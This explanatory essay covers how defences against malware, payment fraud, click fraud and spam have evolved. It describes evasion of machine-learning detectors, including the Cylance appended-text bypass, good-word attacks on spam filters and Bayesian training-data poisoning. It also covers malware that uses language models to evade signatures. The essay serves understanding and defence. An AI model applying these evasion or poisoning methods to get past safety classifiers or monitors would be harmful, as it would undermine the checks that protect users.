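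Around 2010 antivirus companies added cloud reputation. The program on the customer's machine sends a fingerprint of an unfamiliar file to the company's servers, which hold records of how many other customers have the file, when it first appeared and which publisher digitally signed it. A popular program has been on millions of machines for months, but a file made for one victim has no history, so making a new file for each victim, which had defeated byte signatures, now made malware look suspicious. Attackers could still steal a software company's signing certificate or do more of their work with trusted programs already on the victim's machine, but both take more effort than running a packer. Among honest users, the system mainly hurts small software developers, whose new programs have no history either.

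Antivirus companies next trained models on millions of files to tell good ones from bad. Cylance, an American company that BlackBerry bought in 2019, sold a product built around such a model. The product extracted features from a file, including pieces of text inside it, and a neural network turned them into a score.

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed how to fool Cylance's malware detector. They studied the engine and found that it strongly favoured files from a certain video game. Cylance had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to avoid false positives, as SC Media reports. The researchers copied text from the game's main program and added it to the end of malicious files. The added text never runs, so the malware worked as before, but the detector now rated most of the files as harmless.

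Skylight said the method worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. SecurityWeek reported over 83% for the larger sample. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that tracks software flaws, considered the difference unimportant in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) because the attacker's effort would be low at either rate. Finding the weakness had taken expert analysis, but using it took no skill. The same text also worked on many unrelated kinds of malware, which made it close to an antivirus counterpart of a universal jailbreak.

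BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company added tamper checks to the program that extracts features, trained the model to detect when one kind of feature carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It released the fix on 21 July, three days after Skylight's announcement. Skylight had not warned the company in advance, but had kept some details secret, including the name of the game.

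The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough freedom to evade the model, since researchers had fooled similar neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. The published list of text lasted three days after its release, but the underlying method may have lasted much longer. The center advised companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, so that an attacker has to evade several detectors with different weaknesses. Text copied from a game, for example, doesn't hide a known sequence of bytes from a signature check.

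### Watching the machine, and switching off the watcher

An attacker can easily change a file's appearance, but changing what the malware must do is harder. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, has to alter many files in a short time. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which companies adopted widely during the 2010s, detects malware by its behavior. It records which programs start on each computer, what they change and where they connect, and sends the records to a central system. If a sequence of actions looks like an attack, the software or a human analyst can stop the program or disconnect the computer from the network.

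EDR made conspicuous malware risky to use, so attackers began to imitate administrators. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* reports that the three tools ransomware attackers used most that year were Remote Desktop, PowerShell and PsExec, all of which many companies use every day. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and runs PowerShell poses the problem Cohen described with his compiler, because the same action is legitimate for one person and an attack for another. Attackers now had to obtain passwords and spend time learning how each network worked.

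Spies often choose equipment that can't run EDR, such as routers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median attacker remained undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and the median spy for 122 days.

Ransomware gangs more often switch the EDR off. *EDR killers explained*, by the Slovak antivirus company ESET, counts almost 90 tools in active use that do this. Most of them install a legitimate driver (a program that lets the operating system control hardware) with a known flaw, and use its deep access to the system to stop the security software. Blocking every such driver would disrupt businesses that depend on them, so the risk of false positives again protects the attacker. Hiding the ransomware itself would take new work for each version, while a separate tool only has to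 disable the EDR for a short time. Sellers on criminal markets charge hundreds to thousands of dollars for one of these tools, and free versions also circulate.

Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025) has the best figures on how often this works. It covers the ransomware cases that Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, helped investigate.

| Attempt to disable security software | Share of ransomware cases, 2024 |
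|---|---|
| Succeeded | 48% |
| Failed | 4% |
| Not made | 31% |
| Could not be determined | 17% |

Attackers succeeded in 48 of the 52 cases (about 92%) where Cisco Talos could tell that they had tried. That figure almost certainly overstates how weak EDR is, because companies call in investigators after serious attacks, so the sample will contain few of the attacks that EDR stopped early. Talos also found many victims whose security software was set only to report malicious activity, not to block it.

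The practice has since spread. In July 2026 the security company Halcyon described it as standard among the leading ransomware groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026). MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026) warned American state and local governments that a tool used by the gang Qilin can target more than 300 security products.

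### Malware written or altered with AI

Language models can write code, so they might make several of these steps easier for attackers. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware in real operations that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a program that uses Google's Gemini model to generate code that will help it evade signatures. It also describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which were used against Ukrainian organisations and contain large amounts of harmless filler code, generated by a language model, to disguise their purpose. The filler in LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

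Google Threat Intelligence Group says such uses are often experimental. Their effect on detection is probably modest, because packers could already produce a new file for every victim with almost no effort, and behaviour monitoring doesn't depend on what the file looks like. Malware that relies on a hosted model also needs an account, which the provider can close. PromptLock, an experimental ransomware program, avoided this by getting its code from an open-weight model on a server that the attacker controlled (Help Net Security, *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, 2026).

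AI may help attackers more with skilled work. ESET strongly suspects that AI helped write some of the tools that disable EDR. One of them, used by the gang Warlock, tries one commonly abused driver after another until one works. According to Microsoft's annual security report of October 2026, AI has cut parts of an attack, such as finding passwords and moving to other computers on the network, from days to minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes the company's judgement that "none of these represent new attack methods". The speed still hurts defenders, because EDR often relies on a human analyst to read an alert and act on it.

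Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI. But his evidence ends in December 2025, and Help Net Security dates the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack to early July 2026.

### Whether the defenders have succeeded

The first argument for calling antivirus a success is that it protects ordinary users. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm reached millions of computers within days by persuading people to open an email attachment. Outbreaks of that size that need only a careless click have become rare. A worm spreads widely by making many copies of itself, and once a few machines have reported it, cloud reputation can block it on all the others. Microsoft alone blocks about 4.5 million new malware attempts a day (Strazdina, 2025, *Microsoft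 Digital Defense Report 2025*).

Serious attackers also have to work harder than they used to. A ransomware gang now usually needs a way into the network, administrator rights and a way to disable EDR before it can encrypt anything. Gangs pay for tools that disable EDR, and ITWeb reports ESET's view that the popularity of these tools shows how much of an obstacle EDR remains.

However, attackers may simply have moved to richer victims. A few thousand dollars for a tool is a minor expense if a large company pays the ransom, so the higher cost deters petty criminals far more than organised gangs. It is unclear whether the total harm has fallen. *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Kaspersky found a smaller share of organisations affected by ransomware in every region in 2025. But Techzine's *On Anti-Ransomware Day, some good news arrives for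 cyber defenders* reports that the security company NCC Group counted a record 7,900 incidents that year. Antivirus software was also not the only reason mass outbreaks declined, since software makers began to fix flaws faster and mail providers began to block dangerous attachments.

The evidence on mass-produced malware fits a stable advantage for the defender. Attackers produce hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day, and most computer users rarely notice. Defending against ransomware gangs looks more like endless patching, because blocking one tool doesn't seem to make the next one much harder to build. The tools ESET tracks abuse only 35 flawed drivers, and thousands of others exist.

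## Card, account and click fraud since the 1990s

Card fraud is easier to measure than malware, because every fraudulent payment is for a specific amount of money. Banks can also reverse many of these payments, or at least decide who bears the loss. Banks and shops have therefore long treated fraud as a running expense, as supermarkets treat shoplifting.

Until the 1990s a card thief usually needed the card itself or a copy of it. Once shops began selling over the internet, the card number and a few other details were enough, and someone who broke into a retailer's database could steal the details of millions of cards at once. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that criminals can use the details from one such breach for months or even years.

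### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer pays online, the shop's bank sends the request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that supplied the card, called the issuer. The issuer has a second or two to answer. Its software compares the payment with the customer's past spending and with recent frauds, using details such as the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device and the number of payments made with the card in the last hour, and combines these into a risk score. A weekly grocery order to the usual address scores low, while a third electronic gift card in five minutes, bought from an unfamiliar phone, scores high. The issuer approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones. If the score falls in between, it may ask the customer to confirm the payment, for instance by entering a code sent to their phone.

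A malware writer can test a new program in private, but a thief testing a stolen card number has to submit a payment. Thieves often try small payments first, on thousands of numbers. The card issuers receive every attempt, and a burst of tiny payments at one shop helps them find the stolen cards.

The bank learns about many of its mistakes weeks later, when cardholders find unfamiliar payments on their statements and dispute them. In a process called a chargeback, the bank refunds the customer and recovers the money from the shop's bank, which usually takes it from the shop. The bank also learns from the chargeback which payment was fraudulent, so it can retrain its software on real cases.

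Chargebacks are imperfect feedback. Cardholders often have about four months to dispute a payment, which gives a new kind of fraud time to spread, and some customers dispute purchases they made themselves. A declined payment produces no chargeback, so the bank doesn't learn whether it turned away a thief or an honest customer. Some payment companies therefore let through a small random share of the payments they would normally block and see which ones customers dispute. This experiment is acceptable only because a single fraudulent payment does little harm.

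### Why the cheapest amount of fraud is not zero

Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 payments of $100 each, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. It loses $100 on every fraudulent payment it accepts and earns $3 on every good one. The shop can choose between a lenient rule, which stops 80% of the fraud and blocks 0.5% of good payments, and a strict rule, which stops 95% of the fraud and blocks 3% of good payments.

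| | No rule | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments accepted | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Loss from fraud | $100,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Good payments blocked | 0 | 4,995 | 29,970 |
| Lost margin | $0 | $14,985 | $89,910 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $34,985 | $94,910 |

The strict rule lets through a quarter as much fraud as the lenient one but costs almost three times as much overall, which is barely better than having no rule. Compared with the lenient rule, it stops 150 more frauds, worth $15,000, but also blocks 24,975 more good payments, worth about $75,000 in margin.

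With the same figures, accepting a payment that has a probability p of being fraudulent costs the shop $100 × p on average and earns it $3 × (1 − p). The shop should block the payment when 100p is greater than 3(1 − p), which is when p is above 3/103, or about 2.9%. Only about 0.6% of the additional payments that the strict rule blocks are fraudulent, which is well below that threshold.

A seller with a higher margin should accept more risk. If the shop earned $30 on each good payment, the threshold would rise to about 23%, and even the lenient rule would cost more than having no rule. The threshold would rise further if some blocked customers never returned. But the example assumes a fixed number of attacks, and thieves look for shops with lenient rules, so the fraud rate at a shop that accepted every payment would soon rise above 0.1%.

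### What the loss figures show

The Nilson Report, a trade publication for the card industry, measures worldwide card fraud in cents lost per $100 of card payments. Its figure rose from about 5.2 cents in 2012 to about 7.2 cents in 2016. Its *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* gives 6.81 cents for 2022 and 6.58 for 2023, and its *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) gives 6.43 for 2024. The rate stayed between about 5 and 7 cents from 2012 to 2024, even though online shopping grew greatly and criminals stole card details by the million.

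Total losses in 2024 were still $33.41 billion. Nilson Report projects $48.50 billion by 2034, but expects card payments to grow faster, which would lower the rate to about 5.7 cents per $100. A falling rate helps banks and shops, whose income grows with card payments, but criminals can still earn more each year. FICO, which sells fraud detection, emphasises the total instead. Its *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High* reports record European losses of €1,692 million.

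National figures follow a similar pattern, though their definitions differ. In Britain, UK Finance puts card fraud at 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 and 5.7 pence in 2025. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* gives 3.3 cents per €100 for cards issued in the European Economic Area in 2024. In Australia, the rate rose by 12% to 7.9 cents per $100 in 2024, mainly because of online fraud overseas (AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan*). It was back down to about 7.2 cents in the year to June 2025 (AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*).

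Card fraud is therefore a managed loss, and banks and shops recover its cost from the fees and prices that all customers pay.

### What chips and one-time codes changed

The magnetic stripe on older cards holds the same data for every payment. Criminals could copy the data with a small reader hidden in a cash machine and write it onto a blank card. Chip cards, which Britain introduced between 2003 and 2006, contain a secret key and use it to compute a new code for each payment, so a thief who records one code can't use it for the next payment. The key is difficult to extract from the chip, and cardholders, unlike DVD player owners, have no wish to extract it.

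Criminals at first copied the stripes that chip cards still carried and used them in countries without chip readers. British losses to counterfeit cards reached about £170 million in 2008 and then fell as other countries adopted chips. By 2025 they were £4.7 million. Losses from purchases made without the physical card had meanwhile more than doubled, from about £150 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. A chip can't protect a purchase for which the thief only has to type in a number. UK Finance gives these figures for the past decade:

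| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, losses | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchases, losses | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Remote purchases, cases | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| All card fraud, losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |

Some of the rise in online fraud would have happened without chip cards, because online shopping was growing anyway. But making cards harder to counterfeit clearly did not stop card thieves.

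European lawmakers responded to online fraud by requiring strong customer authentication, which took effect in 2020. For many electronic payments, customers must prove who they are in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the resulting code is valid only for that amount and that recipient, so a thief can't use it to pay someone else.

The EBA and ECB found that card payments with strong authentication generally had lower fraud rates than those without it. Fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication, than for domestic payments. That comparison exaggerates the effect of authentication, because payments abroad are riskier for other reasons too. Bank transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it, probably because banks apply it to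 riskier transfers.

The law allows a limited amount of fraud in exchange for convenience. Banks can skip the check on payments that their software rates as low-risk, provided that their overall fraud rate stays below a legal limit. The limit is 13 cents of fraud per €100 for remote card payments of up to €100, and 1 cent per €100 for those of up to €500.

Criminals have adapted by asking victims for the code. For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank persuades the customer to read it out, then makes a purchase or adds the card to a digital wallet on another phone. This takes more work per victim than typing in a stolen number. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss per case, and the average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 to £132 within a decade. Criminals made up for the smaller sums by defrauding more people. In the first half of 2026, after campaigns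 warning customers not to share codes, remote purchase losses fell by 10% and cases by 19% (The Paypers' *UK Finance*).

### Accounts opened with reused passwords

Thieves can also take over an account that already has a card attached. The cheapest method relies on people using the same password on several websites. Attackers obtain a list of email addresses and passwords from one hacked site and have a program try them on shops, banks and email services. If one pair in 200 still works elsewhere, attackers with a list of a million pairs can get into 5,000 accounts. Only the person who broke into the first site had to do the work of getting the passwords, and anyone who buys or copies the list can try them at almost no cost per attempt.

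A website can limit the number of login attempts from one internet address, but attackers then spread them over thousands of hijacked home computers. Websites can also reject passwords that appear on known lists and ask for a second proof of identity when someone logs in from a new device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. Some criminals respond with a SIM swap, in which they get the victim's phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card and then receive the login codes sent to it.

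In Britain, takeovers of card accounts rose from about 21,000 in 2016 to 122,000 in 2023, then fell to 82,000 in 2025, according to UK Finance. These totals include takeovers by any method, not only through reused passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) reports figures from Cifas, a non-profit that runs a national fraud database. Account takeovers of all kinds rose by 5% in the first half of 2026, to nearly 40,000, and takeovers at online shops rose by 84%. Unauthorised SIM swaps increased fivefold to 4,109, which suggests that codes sent by text message have become worth stealing.

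### Click fraud, where nobody files a chargeback

Search engines and advertising networks often charge an advertiser each time someone clicks on an ad. If the ad is on another company's website, that company gets a share of the money, so its owner can profit by clicking on the ad or writing a program that does. A competitor may also click on an advertiser's ads to use up the advertiser's budget. The advertiser sees only that a visitor came and bought nothing, which is also true of most honest visitors.

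In 2005 a gift shop in Arkansas sued Google and other search companies for charging for such clicks. Google settled in 2006 for up to $90 million, and as part of the settlement Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined how it dealt with click fraud. He noted that whether a click is fraudulent depends on the intention behind it, which Google cannot observe. Google therefore has to use rules based on what it can observe, and publishing these rules would help fraudsters avoid them. Even the treatment of honest clicks was open to dispute, since until 2005 Google had charged advertisers twice when a user double-clicked.

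Google's filters discarded suspicious clicks before billing, and its staff later looked for any the filters had missed and refunded the advertisers. Tuzhilin considered these efforts reasonable. He found most of the filters surprisingly simple, but warned that they might stop working well if attacks became more varied. Google said in 2007 that its filters removed just under 10% of all clicks on average, and that refunds after complaints covered less than 0.02%. These refunds may have been rare because few bad clicks got through, or because advertisers could not recognise them. Google had a conflict of interest, because it earned money from every bad click it missed, at least until advertisers lost confidence and left.

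Later schemes imitated human visitors more carefully. Methbot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, used about 1,900 rented servers to load advertisements on fake versions of well-known websites. Its programs faked mouse movements, scrolled and stopped videos halfway through. Its operators also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them to look like home connections. Another scheme, 3ve, ran hidden browsers on 1.7 million infected computers, so its clicks came from real home connections.

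American prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes in November 2018, while the FBI and several companies, including Google, shut down 3ve's network. A court sentenced Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to ten years in prison in 2021. Prosecutors said that Methbot had cost advertisers more than $7 million and that 3ve had cost them more than $29 million. The security company that exposed Methbot had estimated that the scheme made $3 million to $5 million a day, which shows how unreliable estimates of click fraud can be when no victim can report the loss.

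### Who pays when the defence fails

Google's conflict of interest is one example of a wider problem, which the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson studied in banks. In the early 1990s, an American bank had to refund a customer who disputed a cash withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was responsible. British banks usually insisted that their systems were reliable and left the customer to prove otherwise. Anderson found that British banks nonetheless spent more on security than American banks, and still suffered more fraud. He thought their staff had become careless because they knew that complaints would not be taken seriously. The two countries' banks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but later rules have also used liability to encourage security. Card networks, for example, encouraged shops to buy chip readers by making those without one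 pay for counterfeit fraud.

Britain has recently applied this idea to authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. These payments are hard to flag as fraud because the real customer makes them, using the usual device and the correct password. Since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse victims unless they were grossly negligent (LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025 as AI manipulates* (2026)). Banks must cover up to £85,000 per claim and may deduct up to £100 (LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats* (2026)). The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to look for criminals among its customers.

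In the first year, banks repaid 88% of the losses that the rules cover. Computer Weekly puts the amount at £173 million, which would mean the rules covered only about £200 million, roughly a third of a year's push payment losses. Including voluntary refunds, victims got back 61% of all losses in 2025.

The duty has clearly helped victims, but it has not yet reduced total push payment losses, which rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, said the duty had not yet led to better detection (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Surge 17% Annually* (2025)). The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the duty covers. Criminals may therefore be moving to payments for which banks are not liable.

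Losses from scams that redirect a payment meant for a real recipient, such as a solicitor, mostly fell in 2025. Banks can fight these scams by checking whether the recipient's name matches the account. In other scams, the victim pays the intended recipient, but that seller, investment firm or romantic partner is dishonest. Losses from these scams rose by 35% to £437 million. Name checks don't stop them because the name matches, and victims often ignore the bank's warnings. Some of these losses come from scams that began years earlier, so the 2025 figure may exaggerate the recent increase.

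UK Finance argues that liability should extend to technology and telephone companies, because 66% of cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text message. Banks would benefit from sharing liability, but the argument has merit, since a bank that receives a payment order at the end of a six-month online romance has little chance to prevent the deception. In the EEA, the EBA and ECB found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, which gives banks there less reason to prevent fraud.

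### Fraud with the help of AI

AI will probably help criminals most with scams that require a lot of conversation. A romance scam in Britain involves almost ten payments on average, and the criminal may need months of messages to win the victim's trust. A language model can lower the cost of each scam by writing these messages in any language. According to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, finds that criminals use AI to personalise their messages and to pose convincingly as bank employees, police officers and company executives.

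The cost of AI-assisted fraud is difficult to estimate because loss figures do not separate it from other fraud. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but this figure does not measure losses, and BioCatch sells a defence against such attempts. A Barclays survey found that 78% of British adults think AI has made scams more convincing, but this is only evidence of public opinion. Cifas warns of false identities and documents made with AI, yet reports of false identities fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, either because fewer criminals tried or because more of the forgeries went unnoticed.

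Card losses have stayed within their usual range. Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) projects that the worldwide loss rate fell again in 2025, although it lists AI programs that shop for customers as a new uncertainty. British losses from all unauthorised payments were £703.4 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020, and fell another 2% in the first half of 2026. Banks also use AI, and they have far more payment data than criminals do.

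Losses from tricked customers have risen above their usual range in some places. In Britain, they were between £421 million and £583 million a year from 2020 to 2025. They reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, which implies about £630 million for the twelve months to June. In Belgium, fraudulent transfers rose from €216 million in 2024 to €307 million in 2025 (WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026)). The rise across the euro area was smaller, with fraudulent transfers up about 15% in value in the second half of 2025, while card fraud fell slightly (Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026)).

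The pattern fits the idea that AI made criminals more persuasive, but it does not prove that AI is the cause. Britain's previous peak was in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The rise may also have slowed already, since the British figures for early 2026 were about the same as for late 2025. Even with AI, scammers still need a way to receive the stolen money, usually through a "mule" who lends or sells the use of a bank account. Banks can freeze these accounts, and email spammers were vulnerable in a similar way because they depended on payment processing.

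## Email spam and filters since 1997

Spam is unwanted email that people send to every address they can find, usually to sell something, defraud the reader or spread malware. It grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007. Spammers whose messages fail can send a million more for less than $100, whereas card thieves use up stolen card numbers as they test them.

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. In December 2006 a *New York Times* headline announced that spam had doubled. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, which quotes both, argues that Gates was right by one standard, because filters had kept the amount of junk in people's inboxes tolerable even as spammers sent more. The article suggests that better filters encourage spammers to send more, because they also block competing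 spam, so the recipient is more likely to notice a message that gets through.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

Early filters searched for phrases on a hand-written list, and spammers evaded them by misspelling those phrases. In 1997 researchers at Microsoft began building filters that learn from examples. The simplest method, naive Bayes, became popular after the programmer Paul Graham published an essay about it in 2002. Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. It missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, according to the technology site 150sec.

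A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. To score a new message, it takes the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

odds of spam = P(spam)/P(legitimate) × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | legitimate) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | legitimate) × …

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The frequencies in this example are invented:

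| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Weight (log₁₀ of ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 10% | 1% | 10 | +1.0 |
| pills | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | +1.7 |
| online | 20% | 10% | 2 | +0.3 |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| attached | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | −0.7 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. The filter blocks a message only if the odds exceed 100 to 1, because losing a real message is worse than seeing an advertisement. The words in "cheap pills online" multiply the odds by 10, 50 and 2. That makes them 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%, so the filter blocks the message.

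The spammer now adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday". The odds fall to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 to 1. The message is still 80% likely to be spam, but it gets through. Adding the weights in the last column gives the same result, with the score falling from 3.0 to 0.6, below the limit of 2.0.

The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent of the others, so it doesn't account for how odd it is for a pill advertisement to mention a meeting. The added words barely weaken the advertisement, since readers can ignore them, or never see them if they are white text on a white background.

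Spammers also hid incriminating words by writing "vi@gra" or by putting invisible formatting code in the middle of "free". They dropped tricks that stopped working. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, replaced letters with numeric codes that a mail program displays as letters. This was easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely do it, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible code, which is harder to detect, rose from 7% to 15%.

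### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game in which both sides have costs. The spammer gains when a spam message gets through, but every change to the message has a cost. The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the filter's limit, and to make them only if they cost less than the message is worth. In the experiment, adding a word cost 1 and a delivered message was worth 20.

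The filter can take this strategy into account. For each message that looks innocent, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as exactly this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability of spam. A message that falls just below the limit because it contains a few very innocent words then looks suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results for the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail:

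| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguises, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguises, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add words, while the improved one did as well as if nobody had attacked. But the improved filter had two unusual advantages. It was given the spammer's costs, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Spammers used the most innocent words so often that the filter began treating them as signs of spam. The spammers then switched to other words, and the first set became useful again.

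*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) studied spammers who don't know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. They then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through each filter.

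Spammers who added random dictionary words to get past a filter made their messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used those words. Words that were common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without access to the filter.

A spammer who can send test messages does better still. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message just over the limit. The spammer then adds each word in the dictionary to this message in turn, and any word that gets it through is a good one. A longer search also finds which good words have the largest effect.

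| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Short search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Long search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to evade once the spammer could test messages against it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Finding a way past the filter takes many test messages, and whether they are worth sending depends on how many inboxes the spammer can reach. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

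Spammers needed to know which messages had got through. They could open accounts with a large provider and check there, or put an invisible image in each message. When the recipient opened the message, the mail program fetched the image from the spammer's server, which showed the spammer that the message had arrived. To prevent this, mail programs stopped loading images automatically. In a 2004 experiment reported by 150sec, only 0.04% of attempts succeeded without such feedback.

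Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, adding words from the longer search reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by almost 100% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. Retraining works only if the defender does it faster than spammers find new words, so how long a break lasts matters more than whether one exists. How long a new defence lasts matters in the same way, since some techniques that had performed well on Hotmail's old mail stopped working within a week of being introduced because spammers had adapted.

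Retraining also gives attackers a way to corrupt the filter. They send spam full of ordinary business words, the user marks it as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which a poisoned filter blocked more legitimate mail. According to 150sec, researchers at Berkeley showed in 2008 that poisoning 1% of the training messages could make a popular filter unusable. That is 100 messages for one person with 10,000, but an attacker would need far more to poison a filter that learns from hundreds of millions of people.

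### Judging the sender

Because spammers can reword a message without limit, mail providers also began to judge mail by its source. From 1997 they shared blocklists of internet addresses that had sent spam, and refused mail from those addresses. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) explains that blocklists drove spammers to send their mail through botnets, networks of computers that malware controls without their owners' knowledge. Content filters drove them to make every message different. Neither measure stopped spam, but both turned it into work for specialists. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) describes how independent spammers who ran their own online shops gave way to an organised industry of merchants, advertisers and botnet operators. One operator rented out infected computers for $3 a month each.

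Most blocklists were updated only once an hour, and some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Blocklists also blocked legitimate senders who took over an address that a spammer had used. Providers therefore began to score senders on their whole record, much as antivirus companies came to score files. A newly infected computer has no record as a mail server, so even its first messages look suspicious.

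Reports from users made these scores faster and more accurate. Microsoft trained its first filter on the mail of 20 people and then left it unchanged for many months. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. If a spammer sends similar messages to 10 million people, reports from the first few thousand can protect the rest.

Spam filtering favours large providers, which see more mail and more attacks. Reiley and Rao (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, think these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. An attacker can test messages on an account with one of these companies, but the company can watch the tests. Providers also keep their methods secret, and Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, gives three reasons. A good filter is a commercial advantage, and publishing its design would help spammers evade it. Detection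 is also so close to perfect that further refinement may not be worth its cost, which makes existing methods more valuable to protect.

Sender authentication deals with forged addresses. The original email system lets anyone write any address in the "From" line, so a criminal can send a message that appears to come from a bank. Three standards now make this harder:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
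- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed. It also lets the owner ask other providers to reject messages that fail.

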